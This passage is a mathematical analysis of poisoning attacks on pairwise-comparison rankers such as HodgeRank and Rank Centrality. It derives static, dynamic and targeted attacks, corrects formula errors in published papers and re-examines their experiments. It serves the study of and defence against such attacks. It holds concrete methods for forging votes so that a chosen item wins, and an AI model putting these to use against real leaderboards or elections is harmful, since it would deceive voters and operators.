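so the attacker adds most to the comparisons that fit the scores worst. Putting this back into the bracket gives p_ij r_ij²/2 + r_ij⁴/(16λ). The fourth power arises because the attacker gains twice from a large residual: it moves more votes there, and each of those votes costs the ranker more.

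It remains to find the price. The terms that contain λ are λα + Σ r_ij⁴/(16λN). A low price makes the second term large and a high price the first, and their sum is smallest at

λ = √(Σ r_ij⁴ / (16αN)).

At this price the two terms are equal, and the worst loss that the attacker can inflict on the scores θ is

(1/2N) Σ p_ij r_ij² + √((α/4N) Σ r_ij⁴).

The attacker no longer appears in the problem, which is now a least-squares regression on the original votes plus a penalty. The ranker's equilibrium scores minimise this total. Because the total is convex, a computer can find its minimum by repeatedly adjusting the scores to reduce it. A laptop computed the whole attack on a list of 100 items in about a fifth of a second.

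This penalty acts on the residuals, whereas most regression penalties act on the size of the estimates. It covers all ordered pairs equally, including pairs that no one has compared. Two items whose scores differ by g have residuals of 1 − g and 1 + g. The fourth powers of these residuals sum to 2 + 12g² + 2g⁴, which is smallest when g is zero, so a larger α pulls all the scores closer together. Ma and colleagues describe the extreme case, where every possible comparison has the same number of votes and no sensible ranking is possible.

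### The poisoned votes

To recover an attack from the scores, the attacker computes the residuals, then the price, then the poisoned shares q. It multiplies the shares by the original number of votes, or by a somewhat larger number if it is allowed to enlarge the data set, and rounds the results to whole votes.

In the 6-to-4 example with α = 0.01, the equilibrium gap is 0.127. The poisoned shares are 0.67 for A and 0.52 for B, or 6.7 votes to 5.2 for every ten original ones. The flipping game with the same α ended in a tie. The results differ because this derivation doesn't require the shares to add up to 1. The term r_ij²/(4λ) is never negative, so this attacker, like the one with a budget of counts, only adds votes. It adds them on both sides and so wastes part of its budget on A.

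If the shares must add up to 1, the attacker can raise one pair's share only by lowering another's, so the penalty depends on how much the pairs' losses differ from their average. As long as no share reaches zero, the penalty is √α times the standard deviation of r_ij²/2 over all ordered pairs. For two items this is √α|d|, and the equilibrium gap is 0.2 − 2√α, or zero if √α is 0.1 or more. This is the flipping game with k = 10√α.

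Ma and colleagues mention a projection onto the shares that add up to 1 when discussing computational complexity, but the algorithm they print has no such step. Projecting at the end can give a different result from playing the game with a fixed total. In the example, it turns 0.67 and 0.52 into 0.58 and 0.42, which leaves A ahead by 0.15 where the correct equilibrium is a tie. In a tie, all residuals are 1, so every data set with the right total is a best reply, and the attacker cannot work out the equilibrium votes from the scores alone. It has to look for votes to which a tie is also the ranker's best reply.

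The 2021 preprint also contains two errors in its formulas. The proof is correct until its last line, which has Σ r_ij² in place of Σ r_ij⁴, and the theorem and the algorithm repeat the wrong power in the penalty and in λ. The second error is in the step that computes the attack, which maximises q_ij r_ij² − λ(p_ij − q_ij)². The first term should have a factor of ½, and omitting it doubles every change at a given λ.

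These are not cosmetic errors. The table shows HodgeRank's gap after it refits to the poisoned 6-to-4 votes, before any projection or rounding.

| α | Gap with the corrected formulas | Gap with the printed formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.127 | 0.040 |
| 0.04 | 0.092 | −0.035 |

At α = 0.01, the printed formulas move the shares by a mean square of 0.046, more than four times the budget. Once α exceeds about 0.021, they put B first. The corrected attack never does this, however large α is. It also cannot completely reverse a longer list. The penalty stays the same when every score changes sign, so the ranker would flip all the signs if the scores contradicted the original votes on average. In some of Ma and colleagues' simulations, however, the static attack completely reversed a noiseless ranking. Those reversals are not equilibria of the game that the theorem describes.

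## The game in which one player moves first

In a leader-follower game, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before replying. Economists call this a Stackelberg game after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm sets its output before its rivals do. The leader works out how the follower would reply to each possible choice, then picks the one that gives the leader the best outcome. This works only if the leader can't change its choice afterwards.

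Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, apply the idea to spam. An email provider commits to a filter, then spammers test it and rewrite their messages to get past it. Spammers want profit, which is not the exact opposite of what the provider wants, so preparing for the most harmful messages possible is often too pessimistic. The provider does better to prepare for the messages a profit-seeking spammer would choose. If several messages would serve the spammer equally well, the provider assumes the spammer will send the one that harms the provider most.

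Finding the leader's best choice is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another. The outer problem is the leader's, and one of its constraints is that the follower's choice must solve the inner problem. Brückner and Scheffer point out that even the simplest version, in which every goal and constraint is linear, is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves all large cases quickly. A common approach is to replace the inner problem with the equations that its solution must satisfy. If the follower is a ranker using HodgeRank, there is one equation for each item i:

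Σ_j (w_ij + w_ji)(θ_i − θ_j) = Σ_j (w_ij − w_ji).

The right-hand side is the item's wins minus its losses. For A and B, the equation is the earlier condition 10d = 2. If the comparisons connect all the items and the scores sum to zero, the equations have only one solution, so an attacker who moves first knows exactly how the ranker will reply.

The ranker can also move first. In the zero-sum version of the example, a ranker that expects up to three flips commits to a gap of 0, the same gap it would choose in the static game.

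### The 2021 dynamic attack

In the dynamic attack of Ma and colleagues, the ranker leads but doesn't expect an attack, so it fits the clean votes and refits only after the attacker has replied. To keep the poisoned shares q close to the original shares p, Ma and colleagues limit the chi-squared divergence between them:

½ Σ (q_ij − p_ij)² / p_ij ≤ ρ.

Because the divergence divides by the original share, altering a common comparison adds less to it than making the same change to a rare one. In the example, flipping s of the ten votes gives a divergence of s²/48, so three flips require ρ = 0.1875. The divergence is infinite if the attacker adds votes to a comparison that had none. If A had won all ten votes, the attacker could not create a win for B, however large ρ was. The Wasserstein ball in the static attack has no such restriction.

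While the scores stay fixed, each win of i over j adds a known cost to the loss, z_ij = r_ij²/2, where r_ij is the residual. The attacker maximises Σ q_ij z_ij within the ball, with shares that add up to 1. As in the static game, a price can stand in for the limit. At a price of μ per unit of divergence, the solution is

q_ij = p_ij [1 + (z_ij − z̄)/μ],

where z̄ is the average cost of an original vote, provided that no share becomes negative. The attacker scales up the comparisons that fit worse than average, scales down the rest, and lowers the price until it has used the whole budget. At a gap of 0.2, wins for B fit worse than wins for A, so the attacker turns wins for A into wins for B. With three flips, the votes become 3 to 7.

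This attack raises the average loss per vote by √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the costs, which is 0.12 in the example. Ma and colleagues therefore interpret the budget as a regularisation coefficient, which controls how strongly a penalty influences a fit. They base this on earlier work in which a learner minimises its average loss plus such a penalty. But that learner accounts for the worst case when choosing its parameters, while the ranker in the dynamic attack fits the clean votes without a penalty.

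The supplement solves a slightly different problem. There Ma and colleagues replace the chi-squared limit with ½ Σ (q_ij − p_ij)² ≤ ρ Σ p_ij², which is equivalent only if all comparisons have equal shares. In the example the two nearly agree, since three flips now require ρ = 0.173. The replacement does, however, let the attacker invent votes where there were none. Its solution is

q_ij = max(0, p_ij + (z_ij − η)/μ),

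where η is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. A computer finds μ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. On a list of 100 items, the attack took a laptop about 56 milliseconds, less than a third of the time the static attack needed.

The printed derivation has a sign error because it turns the maximisation into a minimisation without reversing the signs of the costs. Implemented as printed, the attack would move votes towards the comparisons that already fit best, and in the example it would increase A's lead to 9 to 1. Anyone who implements the attack from the paper has to reverse those signs first.

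A more basic problem is that the attacker does not anticipate the refit. Ma and colleagues present the attack as a bilevel problem, but the inner problem uses only the clean votes, so its solution is a gap of 0.2 whatever the attacker does. The two levels are therefore two ordinary problems solved one after the other. At the gap of 0.2, three flips raise the loss from 4.8 to 6. When the ranker refits, the gap becomes −0.4 and the loss falls to 4.2, which is lower than before the attack. The attacker has put the wrong item first but has failed to raise the ranker's loss, which was its aim.

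Refitting can only lower the loss, so the attacker's forecast is always an upper limit. The forecast is good for small changes. For a tenth of a flip, the attacker expects the loss to rise by 0.04, and it rises by 0.038 after the refit. For three flips, the attacker expects a rise of 1.2, but the loss falls by 0.6.

Ma and colleagues suggest that "inaccurate supervision" misled the dynamic attacker in some of their tests. In the example, the clean scores that guide the attacker are perfectly accurate when it uses them but go out of date when the ranker refits.

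### Taking turns

Ma and colleagues played a single round of the dynamic game in their tests, but the procedure in their supplement repeats the attack and the refit until the votes stop changing. The table follows this procedure with the sign corrected. The attacker may flip three votes and starts each round from the original 6 to 4 vote.

| Round | Gap the attacker sees | Votes it supplies, A to B | Loss it expects | Loss after the refit | New gap |
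|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.2 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 9 to 1 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3 to 7 | 11.4 | 4.2 | −0.4 |

As in the static game with two flips, the best replies form a cycle. Play alternates between 3 to 7 and 9 to 1 and never reaches the equilibrium gap of 0, so the procedure never ends. If someone stops it after an odd number of rounds, B leads, but after an even number, A leads by four times its honest margin and the attack has not changed the order.

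The procedure settles if the attacker may flip less than one vote in ten. With half a flip, the votes become 5.5 to 4.5, A stays ahead, and the attacker has no reason to change direction. With more than one flip, the procedure cycles. An equilibrium exists in both cases, but players who keep replying to each other's latest move may not find it.

A ranker would do better if it fitted its scores to the pooled votes from all the rounds so far. Suppose the attacker replies to those scores each round, and the votes after the first round are 3 to 7, a gap of −0.4. The attacker then supplies 9 to 1, which makes the total 12 to 8 and the gap 0.2. Another 3 to 7 brings the total to 15 to 15 and the gap to 0. Later rounds can push the gap away from 0, but by less and less, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. Game theorists study a similar process called fictitious play, in which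 each player replies to the other's average past behaviour. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games with finitely many choices.

### An attacker who anticipates the refit

In research on poisoning, the attacker more often moves first. Brückner and Scheffer found this order unnatural for spam, since spammers would have to reveal their future messages before the provider chose a filter. But the order suits ranking, because the ranker has the votes before scoring the items. The attacker then solves the outer problem, and the inner problem is to train on the poisoned data, so the attacker's choice changes the inner solution.

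Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov gave an early version of this game in 2012 for support vector machines, a kind of classifier. They moved a false training example step by step in whichever direction most increased the retrained classifier's loss on separate data. Researchers still use the same structure. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes the inner problem as the defender's training on the poisoned set, and assumes that a defender who doesn't know of the attack discards nothing. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), the attacker adds examples with fixed labels and chooses their features to maximise the trained model's loss on the clean data. The formulation is common enough that *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses it as a test problem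 for a general-purpose solver.

Of these recent versions, the one in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) is the closest to flipping votes. Its attacker changes the responses (the values that a regression tries to predict) of real data points, within a total budget. In HodgeRank, flipping a win changes its response from 1 to −1, so an attacker who could change responses by any amount could flip a vote partway.

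Solving the full problem takes a lot of computation, which *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives as the reason heuristic attacks have become popular. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes one shortcut for attacking models that keep adapting while in use. The attacker approximates the parameters the model will have after adapting to the poisoned data, commonly by using the current parameters. The 2021 dynamic attack in effect uses the same shortcut. The approximation is reasonable if the model changes little with each batch of data, but HodgeRank recomputes all its scores from scratch.

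For two items, the attacker can solve the full problem by hand. After s flips towards B, the ranker's gap is 0.2 − 0.2s. The attacker's best use of its three flips depends on its aim.

Suppose first that the attacker wants to maximize the loss on the poisoned votes after the refit. That loss is 5 − 5d², which is largest at d = 0, so the attacker flips one vote to force a tie and leaves its other two flips unused. This is also the equilibrium of the static game.

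The logistic-regression attack aims instead to maximise the poisoned model's loss on clean data. For HodgeRank, the loss on the original ten votes is 4.8 + 5(d − 0.2)², which depends on how far the gap d has moved from 0.2 but not on the direction. Three flips towards B give a gap of −0.4, three flips towards A give a gap of 0.8, and the loss is 6.6 either way. An attacker with this aim is therefore indifferent between reversing the order and exaggerating A's lead. Loss on clean data is a sensible measure of damage in classification, but here the squared loss penalises excessive confidence in the right order as heavily as a wrong order.

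An attacker who only wants B on top needs two flips, or one if a tie is enough. Two flips leave the ranker's smallest loss unchanged, so the ranker could not detect the attack from the quality of the fit.

| Who leads | Attacker's aim | Votes, A to B | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker, expecting the attack and keeping its scores | Raise the loss | Any within reach | 0 |
| Ranker, not expecting the attack, then refitting | Raise the loss at the clean scores | 3 to 7 | −0.4 |
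| Attacker | Raise the loss after the refit | 5 to 5 | 0 |
| Attacker | Raise the loss on the clean votes | 3 to 7 or 9 to 1 | −0.4 or 0.8 |
| Attacker | Put B first with the fewest flips | 4 to 6 | −0.2 |

With more items, the attacker must also decide which pairs to alter. *Ranking Abuse via Strategic Pairwise Data Perturbations* (Yao, Zheng and Long, 2026) treats this choice as a constrained combinatorial problem for rankings fitted with the Bradley-Terry model. Its method searches for a subset of changes with an especially large effect on the ranking, so the attacker doesn't have to compare every possible combination.

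## What the untargeted attacks did in experiments

Ma and colleagues tested both of their 2021 attacks on simulated votes and on three sets of real votes. The ranker in every test was HodgeRank, which refitted its scores to whatever votes it received.

### The data and the baseline

For the simulations, Ma and colleagues put 10, 20, 50 or 100 items in a random order and generated votes that never contradicted it. HodgeRank recovered the order perfectly for 10, 20 and 50 items. With 100 items it got one of the 4,950 pairs wrong, which can happen even with unanimous votes if some pairs have many more votes than others.

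The first real data set consists of 8,017 comparisons of 30 face photographs. On a crowdsourcing site, 94 volunteers looked at two photographs at a time and picked the person they thought was older. About a fifth of their answers contradict the true ages.

The second, which the paper calls the Dublin election, is the 2002 vote in neighbouring County Meath, where 64,081 voters ranked some or all of 14 candidates. Ma and colleagues turned the ballots into 652,817 comparisons and took the order of first-preference votes as the true ranking. HodgeRank's list agrees only moderately with that order (τ = 0.47), but this isn't really an error, because a candidate whom few voters rank first can still be the second choice of many.

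The third dataset comes from a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. Its "true" order is the one HodgeRank produces from all 221,670 comparisons, and the attacks were applied to a 20% sample of them.

As a baseline, a random attack added 5% new comparisons and deleted 5% of the existing ones. The static and dynamic attacks ran with seven budgets, from 10⁻⁶ to 1 in tenfold steps. The budget is α for the static attack and ρ for the dynamic one, so the two attacks are not necessarily equally strong at the same budget. The table gives Kendall's τ between the true order and the ranking after each attack.

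| Data | No attack | Random | Static, 10⁻⁴ | Static, 10⁻³ | Static, 10⁻² | Static, 1 | Dynamic, 10⁻⁴ | Dynamic, 10⁻² | Dynamic, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.69 | −1.00 | −0.91 | −0.73 | 0.51 | −0.42 |
| 20 items | 1.00 | 0.97 | −0.47 | −1.00 | −0.48 | −0.76 | −0.73 | 1.00 | −0.71 |
| 50 items | 1.00 | 0.94 | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.66 | −0.77 | −0.67 | 1.00 | −0.88 |
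| 100 items | 1.00 | 0.95 | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.83 | −0.71 | 0.49 | −0.94 |
| Age | 0.69 | 0.74 | −0.37 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −0.49 | −0.55 | 0.68 | −0.75 |
| Dublin | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.38 | −0.47 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Sushi | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.96 | −1.00 | −0.73 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The random attack did little harm in any experiment, and it slightly improved the age ranking. The static attack had little effect at its smallest budgets, but reversed most of the list once the budget grew by a factor of ten to a hundred. On the age data, this put the younger faces at the top. Longer lists were reversed at smaller budgets, between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ for ten items and between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ for a hundred.

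Some attacks brought the ranking closer to the true order. With α = 10⁻⁵, the static attack raised τ on the age data from 0.69 to 0.78, and with α = 10⁻⁴ it raised τ on the Dublin data from 0.47 to 0.58. This can happen because the attacker tries to increase the ranker's loss and doesn't know the true order.

### Larger budgets, smaller effects

In the 20-item simulation, the static attack lowered τ to −1 with a budget of 10⁻³ but only to −0.48 with a budget of 10⁻². This is unexpected, because an attacker with the larger budget could leave part of it unused and do at least as much damage.

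Ma and colleagues explain this by counting votes. The static attack adds comparisons that contradict the true order and removes comparisons that agree with it. They argue that once the wrong votes outnumber the right ones, the data could produce a list in any order, so τ need not keep falling. The vote count is a useful observation about the poisoned data, but their conclusion doesn't follow from it. HodgeRank gives one definite list for any connected set of votes, and if every vote were wrong, that list would be close to the reverse of the true one.

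A better explanation is that the attacker plans its votes using scores that become nearly equal when the budget is large. Every residual is then close to 1, so the attacker adds almost the same number of votes to both sides of each pair, and most of these votes cancel out. In the 6-to-4 example, the formulas as printed in the 2021 paper give a gap of −0.12 at α = 1 but only −0.03 at α = 100. Rounding to whole votes can easily change the order of items whose scores are that close, which would explain why the longer lists were partly scrambled.

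The dynamic attack gave even stranger results in the simulations, with severe damage at the smallest budgets, little or none at some middle ones, and severe damage again at a budget of 1 for the longer lists. Ma and colleagues call this a U-shaped curve, although τ rises and then falls, so only the damage is U-shaped. They attribute it to the budget's role as a regularisation coefficient, but this ranker's fit has no penalty for the budget to control.

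The results at small budgets also conflict with the attack's limit. Under the chi-squared limit, the shares can change by at most √(2ρ) in total, and each flip counts twice, so the attacker can flip at most √(2ρ)/2 of the votes. For ρ = 10⁻⁶ this is 0.07%, or five of the 8,017 age comparisons. The simplified limit in the supplement allows about the same number if the volunteers compared all pairs about equally often. Yet at this budget τ on the age data fell from 0.69 to −0.55. The random attack changed about 800 votes and did no harm.

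Five flipped votes might swap a few neighbouring photographs in a list of 30, but they can't reverse most of the list. The program probably changed the votes much more than its stated budget allowed, so these figures do not show that tiny changes can break HodgeRank.

On the Dublin data, the dynamic attack never brought τ below zero. Ma and colleagues suggest that the corresponding Nash equilibrium might favour the ranker, but a single round of attack and refit can't show whether it does.

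### Are the reversals equilibria?

Complete reversals are hard to square with the saddle point that the static attack is supposed to produce. Since the penalty ignores a change of every score's sign, only the fit to the original votes can tell the ranker's scores θ from −θ. Let m_i be item i's wins minus its losses, as a share of all the original votes. Expanding the squares gives

fit(−θ) − fit(θ) = (2/N) Σ m_i θ_i,

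where N is the number of ordered pairs. If θ minimises the fit plus the penalty, this difference cannot be negative. But suppose that θ ranked the items in exactly the reverse order of their net wins. The largest m_i would then go with the smallest scores, and since the m_i add up to zero, the sum would be negative. Changing all the signs would improve the ranker's total, so θ was not the minimum after all.

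This rules out a complete reversal of the order of net wins. That order can differ from the true order, because an item with many comparisons can collect more net wins than a better item with few. Even so, no saddle point in the simulations can have a τ of −1. The sum also equals the average of θ_i − θ_j over the original votes, where i is the winner of each vote, and in noiseless data the winner is always the better item. Scores that completely reversed the true order would make all these differences negative, however unevenly the votes were spread.

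A much stronger result holds if all pairs have the same number of votes: the minimum never places an item below one with fewer net wins. At worst, it pulls the two close together. Exchanging any two items' scores doesn't change the penalty, which covers all pairs equally, or the part of the fit that depends on squared gaps. Only −(1/N) Σ m_i θ_i changes, and it is lower when the item with more net wins has the higher score.

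The sushi data come close to this case. Complete rankings of ten items, 4,926 of them, would produce exactly the 221,670 comparisons reported, so each of the 45 pairs should have 4,926 comparisons, and a random fifth of the data should still be spread fairly evenly across the pairs. At a saddle point, the sushi should stay in nearly the original order, but the static attack lowered τ to −1 at budgets of 10⁻² and 10⁻¹.

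All four simulated lists also reversed completely at some budget. With 100 items, τ went from 0.9996 to −0.9996, as it would if HodgeRank's clean list, including its one misordered pair, were exactly reversed. Rounding near-ties to whole votes is not a plausible cause, because a random order of ten items is the exact reverse of the true order only once in 3.6 million times.

The results from the real elections and surveys are a little less consistent. On the Dublin data, τ went from 0.4725 to −0.4725, which again fits a complete reversal. But the true winner's reported position moved from 13th of 14 to 8th, whereas a reversal would have put it second. For sushi, the paper reports the true winner in fourth place with a τ of −1, which is impossible because a τ of −1 would put the winner last. At least one of the two measures must be wrong for those data.

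Refitting the scores is another check, since it changes nothing at a true saddle point. The printed algorithm fails this check. The votes it adds pull two items together with 4(3 + g²) times the force of its penalty, where g is the gap between their scores. The attack is thus at least twelve times as strong as the scores allow for, because of the two errors in the printed formulas. The refitted scores end up closer together than planned, and with a large enough budget they cross over.

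So a reversal is a sign that the attack has gone past the saddle point. This is a mistake by the attacker's official aim, because a complete reversal leaves the ranker with a lower loss than a tie does. If all pairs of ten items have equally many votes and the votes are unanimous, HodgeRank's loss after fitting is 0.13 per vote whether the votes are all right or all wrong, compared with 0.5 at a tie. Ma and colleagues judge the result by τ, however, and by that measure a reversal is a success.

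The cause of the overshoot is less clear. The printed formulas could produce one, but not at the thresholds seen in the simulations. For ten items with equally many votes per pair, they would give a tie at α of about 0.000016 and reverse the list beyond it, whereas the experiment still had τ = 1 at 0.0001. The program may have scaled the budget differently, or the votes may have been very uneven. In either case, the reversals still wouldn't be equilibria, because the sign argument doesn't depend on the size of α.

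### How many fake votes is a budget?

A budget of 10⁻⁴ sounds tiny. To see what it means in votes, suppose again that all pairs have equally many, and that the attacker flips a fraction f of the votes on each pair. The static budget then allows

f = N√α / 2.

For ten items, N is 90, so α = 10⁻⁴ lets the attacker flip 45% of all votes. That isn't quite enough to overturn a unanimous list, and τ stayed at 1. The next budget tested, 10⁻³, is enough to flip every vote. For 50 or 100 items, even the smallest budget, 10⁻⁶, doesn't limit the number of flips. Yet the static attack left τ at 0.98 or higher at that budget, so the budget alone doesn't predict the damage well.

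The random attack added and deleted one vote in twenty, while the static attack could move nearly half of the votes or more. Ma and colleagues did not have the two attacks change the same number of votes, so the table does not show how much of the static attack's damage came from choosing votes well and how much came from changing more of them. At α = 10⁻⁴ on ten items, the static attack did less damage than the random attack.

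A count of votes would be easier to interpret. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) counts how many matches someone must change to alter a leaderboard in a given way. Its procedure estimates each match's influence on the result, selects the most influential matches without refitting the ranking, and then refits it to check the actual effect. An operator can compare this count with the number of accounts an attacker could plausibly create.

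Even a count of comparisons can be misleading for elections. The Dublin attacker could alter each comparison separately, but a complete ballot of 14 candidates contains 91 comparisons that must all be consistent with one order. Some sets of poisoned comparisons may therefore not correspond to any set of ballots. An election attacker would face the different problem of forging whole ballots, with a different budget.

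The tests also cover only one kind of ranker, HodgeRank with the squared loss and no filter for suspicious votes. Ma and colleagues leave attacks on spectral methods such as Rank Centrality, and on rankers with defences, to future work. In their 2024 paper, they call the existing attacks impractical because the attacks assume an ideal opportunity and an attacker with excessive powers.

A low τ also does not mean that the attacker has changed the winner. At a budget of 1, the dynamic attack reversed the order of most pairs in the lists of 10 and 20 items (τ = −0.42 and −0.71), but the best item stayed in first place both times.

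## Choosing the winner: targeted attacks as fixed points

The 2021 attacks raise the ranker's loss but do not control which item wins. In 2022, Ma and colleagues proposed a method for an attacker who wants a particular item to win. The attacker chooses the scores it wants the ranker to publish, then works backwards to find votes that produce them.

### Two mappings

The attacker's mapping, T_A, turns a desired list of scores into poisoned votes. The ranker's mapping, T_R, turns votes into fitted scores. One after the other they take scores to scores, and a target θ* is a fixed point if it comes back unchanged:

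T_R(T_A(θ*)) = θ*.

An attacker who wants B to win may pick any target from the set

{θ : θ_i ≤ θ_B for every item i}.

In their experiments, Ma and colleagues use only a few members of this set. They reassign the scores from the clean votes, giving the highest score to the favourite and keeping the other items in their old order behind it. In the 6-to-4 example, A and B swap their scores of 0.1 and −0.1, so the target gap is −0.2.

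Votes that produce such a target always exist, because the attacker can swap the items' names throughout the data, and a ranker who treats all items alike will return the same scores under the new names. This turns 6 to 4 into 4 to 6, and it works against both Rank Centrality and HodgeRank. On a long list, though, it could require rewriting much of the data, so it is more useful to ask how small a change is enough to produce the target.

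Every target within reach is a fixed point of the combined mapping, because T_A constructs votes to produce whichever target is chosen. Fixed-point theorems usually identify only one point or a few. Ma and colleagues quote a theorem about contractions, which are mappings that bring any two points closer together and have exactly one fixed point. The combined mapping isn't a contraction, because it returns two different reachable targets unchanged and so leaves the distance between them the same.

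### The smallest change that works on HodgeRank

With the residuals r_ij = 1 − θ_i + θ_j, HodgeRank's equation for item i (its first-order condition) becomes

Σ_j w_ij r_ij = Σ_j w_ji r_ji.

The ranker knows the weights w and solves for the scores θ. The attacker has already chosen the scores, so the residuals r are known, and it solves the same equations for the weights. The equations are linear in whichever of the two is unknown. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) surveys problems of this kind, where the solution is given and the task is to find data that would make it optimal.

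Ten items give only nine independent equations for 90 weights, so a great many data sets would do. The attacker takes the one nearest to the original votes w⁰, minimising

½ Σ (w_ij − w⁰_ij)²

subject to the equations and to w_ij ≥ 0. The solution has a simple form:

w_ij = max(0, w⁰_ij + (μ_i − μ_j) r_ij).

Each item i has one number μ_i, and the attacker adjusts these numbers until the equations hold. A high μ_i gives item i more wins and fewer losses.

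With two items and a target gap of −0.2, the condition is 1.2 w_AB = 0.8 w_BA, so B needs 1.5 times as many wins as A. The nearest such point to 6 and 4 is about 3.69 and 5.54, which rounds to 4 and 6, the same result as two flips. However, minimizing the squared distance does not minimize the number of votes changed. The solution changes the two weights by 3.85 in total, while deleting about 3.33 of A's wins would give the same gap.

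An example with three items shows which comparisons the attacker changes. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 6 to 4, which gives A, B and C scores of 0.13, 0 and −0.13. The attacker wants C to score 0.13, A to score 0 and B to score −0.13.

| Pair | Original votes | Nearest votes that give the target | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6 to 4 | 5.97 to 4.04 | 6 to 4 |
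| A against C | 6 to 4 | 3.81 to 5.67 | 4 to 6 |
| B against C | 6 to 4 | 3.59 to 5.39 | 4 to 5 |

Almost all of the change falls on C's own comparisons. After rounding, HodgeRank scores C at 0.11, A at 0 and B at −0.11, which is the right order with slightly smaller gaps.

### The theorem for HodgeRank

The ranker in this model adds a small penalty, λ Σ θ_i², to the loss so that it has exactly one minimum. The attacker's condition then becomes

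Σ_j w_ij r_ij − Σ_j w_ji r_ji = 2λθ_i.

Theorem 2 of Ma and colleagues covers an attacker who can see and change every vote. It assumes that the attacker's problem has a solution that meets the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard equations for a minimum under constraints. It also assumes that the attacker finds the votes with the alternating direction method of multipliers, using a penalty parameter between 0 and (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. This algorithm alternates between satisfying the equations and removing negative weights, and it increases a multiplier on any disagreement that remains. Under these assumptions, the target is the global minimum of the ranker's penalised loss on the poisoned votes.

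Most of the proof shows that the algorithm converges. The result that matters for ranking follows in one line, because the votes satisfy the ranker's first-order condition, and a loss with a single minimum can satisfy it at only one set of scores. The paper also gives the printed range for the wrong parameter. In the proof, that range limits the step size for updating the Lagrange multipliers, while the penalty may be any positive number.

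A second, more serious slip is that the attacker's problem as printed multiplies the regularisation term by the weights, when the term should stand alone. A data set with no votes then satisfies the constraint for every target. For example, a target gap of −2 is unattainable because a fitted gap never goes below −1. With a negligible λ, the printed problem's only solution for this target is to delete all ten votes, which produces a tie. The theorem's assumptions hold, but its conclusion fails. If the regularisation term is left unweighted, no weights satisfy the constraint for this target, so the theorem's assumptions exclude it.

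The theorem also assumes that votes can be fractional. Rounding them did no harm in the examples above, but the proof does not bound the harm it could do in a close race.

### Votes the attacker can't see

If some votes are hidden, the attacker has to guess them. In Ma and colleagues' method, the attacker searches for hidden votes that reproduce the ranker's published scores when combined with the visible votes, and produce the target when combined with the poisoned votes. The program solves for the hidden and poisoned votes together and minimises only the change to the visible votes, so it selects the hidden votes that make the attack look easiest.

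In the earlier case, the five visible votes are 2 for A and 3 for B, the hidden votes are 4 to 1 for A, and the published gap is 0.2. The program estimates a hidden split of 2.5 to 0 and changes the visible votes to 0.27 for A and 4.15 for B. Combined with the real hidden votes, this gives a gap of −0.09, so B wins by less than half the intended lead.

That success is partly luck, because the number of votes can't be inferred from the gap. With 95 hidden votes, split 58 to 37, the published gap would still have been 0.2 and the program would have computed the same attack, which would have left A well ahead. An attacker who knows the total number of votes could add it as a constraint, but the published method does not. Anyone who implements the method should also check the printed update for the visible votes, which uses the matrix for the original scores instead of the one for the target.

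### What happens to the rest of the list

An attacker that only cares about the winner doesn't need to fix every score. In the three-item example, the full target takes 7.7 units of change to the weights, while flipping two of A's wins over C takes 4 and already ties all three items. *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025) distinguishes several versions of inverse optimisation, including one where the desired solution is known only in part and another where several solutions are acceptable. Requiring only that B come first is a target of this looser kind.

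A separate group reached the same problem from expert judgement, where one person states by how much each alternative beats each other one. *Almost optimal manipulation of a pair of alternatives* (Szybowski, Kułakowski and Ernst, 2023) looks for a near-smallest change that swaps two chosen items, to measure how hard a ranking is to manipulate. *Establishing a leader in a pairwise comparisons method* (Szybowski, Kułakowski and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to choosing a winner. Their method scores each item by the average of its row in the table of judgements, which is the same kind of average HodgeRank gives when all pairs have equally many votes.

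Their basic step finds the nearest table in which two given items tie. Both items get the average of their two scores, and no other score changes. One of their algorithms repeats this step, each time tying the attacker's chosen item with the current leader. In their example, four items score 3, 2, 1 and −6, and the attacker wants the last one to win. It ties with the first at −1.5, then with the second at 0.25, and then with the third at 0.625. The chosen item now shares first place with the third, but the other three items are in reverse order, with the original winner last.

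A second algorithm moves the favourite up one place at a time. It ends with scores of 1.375, −0.25, −2.5 and 1.375, which keep the other three items in order. It changes the table by a straight-line distance of 24.4, compared with 23.2 for the first algorithm. Projecting once onto the set of all scores that put the fourth item on top would give a smaller distance of 20, but would tie all four items at zero. Keeping the rest of the list looking normal thus takes a larger change, which an attacker may well find worthwhile.

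Szybowski and colleagues ran both algorithms on 102,500 random tables of five to nine items. Longer lists needed more steps in most settings, but the number of steps had no evident link to how inconsistent the judgements were. By this measure, inconsistent rankings were no easier to manipulate than consistent ones.

### Working backwards to a random walk

Rank Centrality's scores π are the long-run shares of a walker's time, and they satisfy

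π_j = Σ_i π_i P_ij,

where P_ij is the probability of moving from i to j. In matrix language π is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue 1. The ranker knows P and looks for π. An attacker who has chosen π must find a P, and this is an inverse eigenvalue problem. Like the equations for HodgeRank, it has many solutions.

The easiest ones are reversible, which means that the walker moves from i to j exactly as often as from j to i:

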